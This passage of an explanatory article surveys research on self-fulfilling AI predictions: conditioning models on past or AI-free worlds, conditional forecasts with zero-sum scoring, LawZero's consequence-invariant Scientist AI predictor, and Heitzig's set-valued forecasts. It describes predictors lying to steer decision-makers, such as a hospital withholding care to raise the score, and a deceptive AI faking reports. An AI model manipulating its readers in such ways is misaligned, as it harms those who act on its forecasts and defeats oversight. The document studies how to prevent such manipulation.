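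A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the "ignore" number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn, and the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability to a deceptive AI existing and faking that result. Out of ten million worlds, 1,000 contain the deceptive AI, and the reported result is "ignore" in all of them. It is also "ignore" by chance in about 10,000 of the others. Seeing an "ignore" report therefore raises the model's probability of deception from 0.01% to 1,000 in 11,000, or about 9%.

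Replacing the 1-in-1,000 draw with a coin toss would lower the probability of deception to 0.02%, but people who kept to such a commitment would have to ignore half of the model's answers. Other unlikely conditions in the prompt raise the probability again. If all the conditions together have a 1-in-10,000 chance of arising without deception, deception is as likely as not, and at one in a million it is 99% likely. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prior probability the model assigns to a deceptive AI already existing limits how improbable a condition can safely be. This restriction is serious because the things people most want to ask for, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem within a year, are improbable.

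A lucky draw may also lead the model to assign a higher probability to its observations coming from a simulation, where convenient coincidences are easy to arrange. The people in the predicted world might likewise suspect that they are in a simulation and behave differently.

Even if the model fully believed such a report, its unread answer could still affect events through other AI systems that predict it, as with the two counterfactual oracles.

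### Predicting only the past

A forecast cannot change what has already happened, so Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about times before the model existed, provided the model knows it isn't in the past itself. They describe two ways to do this. Developers can stop the training data at some date and ask only about the period between that date and the model's creation. Or they can train on recent data as well and condition the model on a past that differs from the real one.

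Stopping the data early also makes deception a less likely explanation for surprising reports, because the model's beliefs come from a time when powerful AI was less likely to exist. The drawback is that the model knows less. Developers have recently built models with much earlier cut-offs, though to study history and human behaviour rather than to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens, or fragments, of text from before 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents. The training text for these models presumably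 contains nothing that would lead them to blame a superintelligence for a surprising report, but the models are also of little use for research that depends on later discoveries.

Training on recent data avoids that loss but makes the model's conclusions harder to predict. If users tell a model trained on data up to 2022 that a nuclear war took place in 2020, its training data will contradict them. The model might answer as if the war had happened, as intended, or it might treat the report as fiction or as tampered evidence. *Time Machine Experiments* also notes that asking a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably stop it from using what it learned later.

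Neither approach removes the evidence that the model exists. A model might infer from its own size, design and training data that people went on to build large AI systems. If its predictions take this as given, every past it considers will lead to its own creation, and it will again be predicting a world that contains itself. Restricting questions to the time before its creation doesn't fully solve this, because AI might have developed faster in an altered past, and the model may lack information about when it was built. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the resulting predictions were self-fulfilling only in the hypothetical world. But a prediction that would come true in many different worlds could still be dangerous in ours.

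A further problem arises if the predicted world does not contain the model itself but does contain others trained in much the same way. The model may reason that whatever it answers, they will probably answer too. It has no causal influence on them, but it can still choose its answer as if it were choosing theirs too. If people in that world act on those answers, the model can score best by picking an answer that would come true if they all gave it, just as it could if people were reading its own answer.

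### Worlds without powerful AI

For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all. Excluding AI systems with harmful goals would be enough to avoid imitating a deceptive AI, but avoiding self-fulfilling predictions also requires excluding harmless predictors, because they can pass on another model's influence. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the output, and somewhat more hopeful about conditioning on a world without powerful AI.

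Users could condition on events that would have held back AI development, such as a solar flare, the destruction of chip factories, or even a nuclear war that left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The limit on improbable conditions still applies, and it depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not the user's. If the model assigns a lower probability to nuclear war than to a deceptive AI, it will treat reports of a war mainly as evidence of deception. Users could ask the model beforehand for the probability of a future event, but this is much harder to do for an altered present. If a model could reliably simulate an altered past, users could have it simulate a world without AI over a long period and read the research produced there.

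Hudson and Treutlein had already argued that only a world in which oracles cannot exist would prevent oracles from reaching fixed points together, but they did not know how to train for it. Developers can hide a real answer and see what happens, but they can't observe how a question turns out in a world where nobody can build an oracle. It is also hard to say what such a world should leave out, since trading programs already make forecasts that move markets, and people can create a price bubble without any machine. The further the imagined world is from ours, the fewer questions predictions about it can help with. Researchers there might still produce good work on AI alignment, but they would have no reason to work out how governments could delay the development of dangerous AI.

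## Allowing the prediction to have effects without letting the predictor steer

People usually consult a predictor because they intend to act on the answer, so a forecast for a world where nobody reads it may be of little use. Several newer proposals let the answer affect the real world but try to remove either the predictor's incentive to exploit that effect or its opportunity to choose between outcomes.

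### Forecasting the result of each action

A forecast often affects the outcome only through what its reader does. A hospital can then ask separately for a patient's risk of death if given extra care and if not. The answers may change what the hospital does, but they don't change the risk under either choice, so each question has one correct answer. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts of this kind when they project temperatures for several levels of emissions.

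A conditional forecast can be correct even where no ordinary forecast could be. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so every ordinary forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast that gives the wave a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it is correct whatever the officials do.

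The difficulty lies in scoring. Developers can check only the forecast for the action that somebody takes, so a predictor can lie about the others at no cost. Hudson recounts an example that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and a decision-maker takes whichever the predictor rates higher. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected score is log 0.5 = −0.693. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score is

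0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie raises the predictor's score and halves the chance of success. Nobody discovers it, because nobody tries the first action.

The hospital faces the same problem. The patients described earlier have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. An honest forecast of 90% has an expected quadratic score of 0.91, against 0.84 for an honest forecast of 20%, so the predictor scores higher if the hospital withholds the extra care. It can cause this by truthfully reporting a 90% risk without the extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it.

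Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Later work showed that the decision-maker can restore honesty by taking every action with nonzero probability. But a hospital is unlikely to agree to pick a bad treatment at random, and making the probability of bad actions very small would require enormous amounts of training data.

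### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. If there are n predictors, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [the sum of s(pⱼ, q) over all the other predictors j] / (n − 1).

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper score, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the true probability after that action. The scores always add up to zero.

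With two predictors and the quadratic score, the first receives (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)². The penalty for the event's uncertainty, q(1 − q), is the same for both and cancels. A predictor therefore gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, because its rival would benefit equally.

Honesty also depends on how the decision-maker combines the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both predictors tell the hospital that the risk is 90% without extra care and 95% with it. The hospital withholds care, and both score zero. If either predictor instead reported the true risk with care, 20%, the hospital would give care. The rival's forecast would then be off by 75 percentage points, and the honest predictor would gain 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

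Suppose both predictors falsely claim that the risk without care is only 10%. If one switches to the true 90%, the hospital still follows the other's 10% and withholds care, and the honest predictor gains 0.8² = 0.64. Hudson proves more generally that in any equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone, every predictor is honest about the best action and the decision-maker takes it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

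Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences favoured the actions with the most attractive forecasts. Training accounted for each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so it could reward manipulation. With an ordinary score, the networks became the most accurate about the chosen action because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, while the user's utility (how good the results were for the user) levelled off. With the zero-sum score, overall accuracy and utility both kept rising.

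A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a network against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing the influence on the user from the training calculation. Hudson also compared two slightly different predictions from the same network, made by randomly switching off some of its units. This reduced manipulation faster and gave the user better results.

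### The limits of conditional forecasts

Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The experiment with slightly different predictions suggests that small disagreements do no harm, but the theory does not yet cover predictors with different information. The theorems also describe only equilibria, and they depend on each predictor exploiting any false report by its rival. If a model assumed that its copy would always give the same report, it would expect a score of zero whatever it reported, and would have no incentive to report honestly.

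Even in equilibrium, predictors have little incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. This matters if developers want to use the forecasts to train another system to judge different actions. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by occasionally choosing among those that look acceptable, without having to try a disastrous one.

The list of actions must also cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, but the forecast can still influence which dish they order, and so whether it comes true. Listing the actions in more detail helps, and the longer list need not take long to search. By repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other, a decision-maker could find the best of a million in about 20 comparisons. But a share price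 forecast affects thousands of investors, and no single decision-maker can list their possible reactions and choose one.

Boeken and colleagues state this requirement precisely. If we know only which things can cause which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the condition blocks every causal path from the forecast to the outcome. They acknowledge that this may be hard to justify in practice.

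They also prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when every path is blocked. Suppose people choose an unpredictable action whenever the forecasts are right or nearly right, and a predictable one when the forecasts are wrong in a particular way. The predictor can then score best by being wrong even about the action people take, whereas in Othman and Sandholm's example the forecast for that action is accurate.

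Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first rewards the predictor according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. It can add a bonus for accuracy, provided the bonus is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This requires someone to write down what the decision-maker values, and it rewards the predictor for producing outcomes.

The second solution is the score mentioned earlier, which estimates the gap between a forecast and the probabilities it produces. It doesn't require anyone to state their values, but it checks only forecasts about actions that people take. The hospital's predictor would neither gain nor lose by exaggerating the risk of extra care.

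### Predictors that ignore their own effects

Hudson and Treutlein had earlier hoped for a consequence-blind predictor, one that treats the rest of the world as the same whatever it predicts, so that only one answer is correct. It would have to leave out its influence on readers and anything its answer implied about what similar predictors would say. They thought training was unlikely to produce such a predictor by default, and they knew of no way to make it more likely.

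Hubinger and colleagues also doubted that anyone could define consequence-blindness well enough or train a predictor to have it. Training on historical data leaves open whether the predictor is consequence-blind. If developers instead score forecasts that people have read, the score depends partly on the effects that the predictor should ignore.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) places the requirement on the training process instead. It describes the predictor at the centre of the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, is developing. The predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. The data record most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to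 explain what people say instead of imitating them.

Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the model's outputs. This rules out, for example, publishing forecasts from several versions of the predictor and then keeping the version whose forecasts came true most often. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it happen. Training that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers creates no incentive for it to make its own predictions come true.

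Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, for both predictors and training. Roughly, swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely must make no difference. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step comes true once published, so a predictor could use its forecasts to push the number towards a target. If the number starts at zero and the two directions are otherwise alike, a consequence-invariant predictor cannot push it towards +5 from both above and below, because it must treat −5 the same way. But it could still push the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

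A consequence-invariant predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside. In the bank-run example, it would estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper published 10%, 60% or any other figure. The predictor never has to choose a fixed point, because each of these estimates has a single correct value and training sends no signal back to the predictor through the published figure.

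### Who chooses the fixed point

Ordinary code outside the predictor makes that choice. It looks for forecasts that the predictor would still give after they were published. If there are several, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that comes closest to meeting this condition. It can also withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of harm too much. In the bank example, the code would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and it would publish 10% if its designers had listed a bank run as a harm.

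The earlier objection to rewarding a predictor for choosing the best fixed point applies here too, because someone still has to say which outcomes are better. Bengio and colleagues allow some seemingly value-free criteria, such as accuracy on past data or the size of the mismatch between a forecast and its effect. But these criteria cannot distinguish between the bank's three forecasts, which all come from the same predictor and have a mismatch of zero. The choice between them therefore depends on what the designers regard as harmful.

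Bengio and colleagues accept that defining harm is a very difficult normative question, and that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the outside code and their analysis of the system, not what the predictor learns. This defence is reasonable when the code chooses among three probabilities and one of them means a bank run. It is less convincing when different fixed points benefit different people, as when a share price could either rise or fall. If the code searched a very large number of possible answers for the one with the lowest predicted harm, it could find answers that exploit gaps in the definition or errors in the predictor.

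### What the safety theorem establishes

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* gives an upper bound of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with the outside code checking its answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they perform on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply the share in a group.

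The proof is a few lines of algebra. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They do not prove that C and R are small, and neither can be calculated in practice. They argue that C should be small because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They argue that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, and the predictor must wrongly approve all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, since real errors would not be independent.

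This argument gives little protection against a self-fulfilling forecast that needs no coordination. A single published forecast of 90% could cause the bank run, and it would be accurate. Protection then depends on the outside code and its definition of harm. The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time, so it does not address predictors that respond to each other's forecasts.

The case also assumes that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, and that the outside code keeps the system safe even when the predictor matches the posterior exactly. The paper gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method for doing it. It also does not establish exactly how the ban on signals from consequences relates to the mathematical definition, and that definition is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour.

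### Reporting every answer that could hold

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing among fixed points. A fixed rule determines the set, so the oracle has no choice about what to report. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

Requiring a set to contain the probability that results from announcing it is not enough to determine which set to report. In the start-up example, {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement but don't overlap, so there is no single smallest set to report. The whole range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

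Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

This means that if the founder acts on any subset of C, the resulting probability is also in C, and that every probability in C results from acting on some subset of it. The empty set is one of these subsets and stands for no answer, so C always contains the chance of success without a forecast. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest such C exists, because enlarging C can only add to the collection on the right.

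One can build the set up from a single value, the start-up's 40% chance of success without a forecast. Announcing 40% produces a chance of about 31%, which joins the set. Announcing 31% alone produces about 23%, and announcing 31% and 40% together produces about 27%, so these join too. The process continues until the set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, along with scattered values up to 40%. The set includes the fixed point at 10% but not those at 80% and 90%, because the starting value of 40% lies below the unstable fixed point at 80%, and the reactions drift down from there to 10%.

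Heitzig considers a more even-handed rule that starts with 40% and all three fixed points. It produces the interval from 10% to 90%, which omits nothing but is almost useless as a forecast. In Heitzig's model, ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the result towards 40%, so announcing this interval gives the start-up a 41% chance of success. The chance is about 22% if the oracle announces the smallest set instead. Neither rule leaves the oracle any discretion, but whoever chooses between the rules still affects the founder's prospects.

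The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the actual probability, that reactions change smoothly, and that people never react more extremely to a range than they would to the values within it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach from there. If the bank had a 50% chance of a run without a forecast, the oracle would report 10% to 50%. If the chance were 70%, it would report 70% to 90%, and the announcement could make a run more likely. The rule prevents the oracle from favouring any outcome, including a good one.

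Heitzig suggests that such a rule could replace the criteria the Scientist AI's outside code uses to choose among fixed points, although that code publishes one probability and Heitzig's rule gives a set. The oracle would also need to know how people would react to many sets it never announces. An outcome can be observed only for the announced set, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others.
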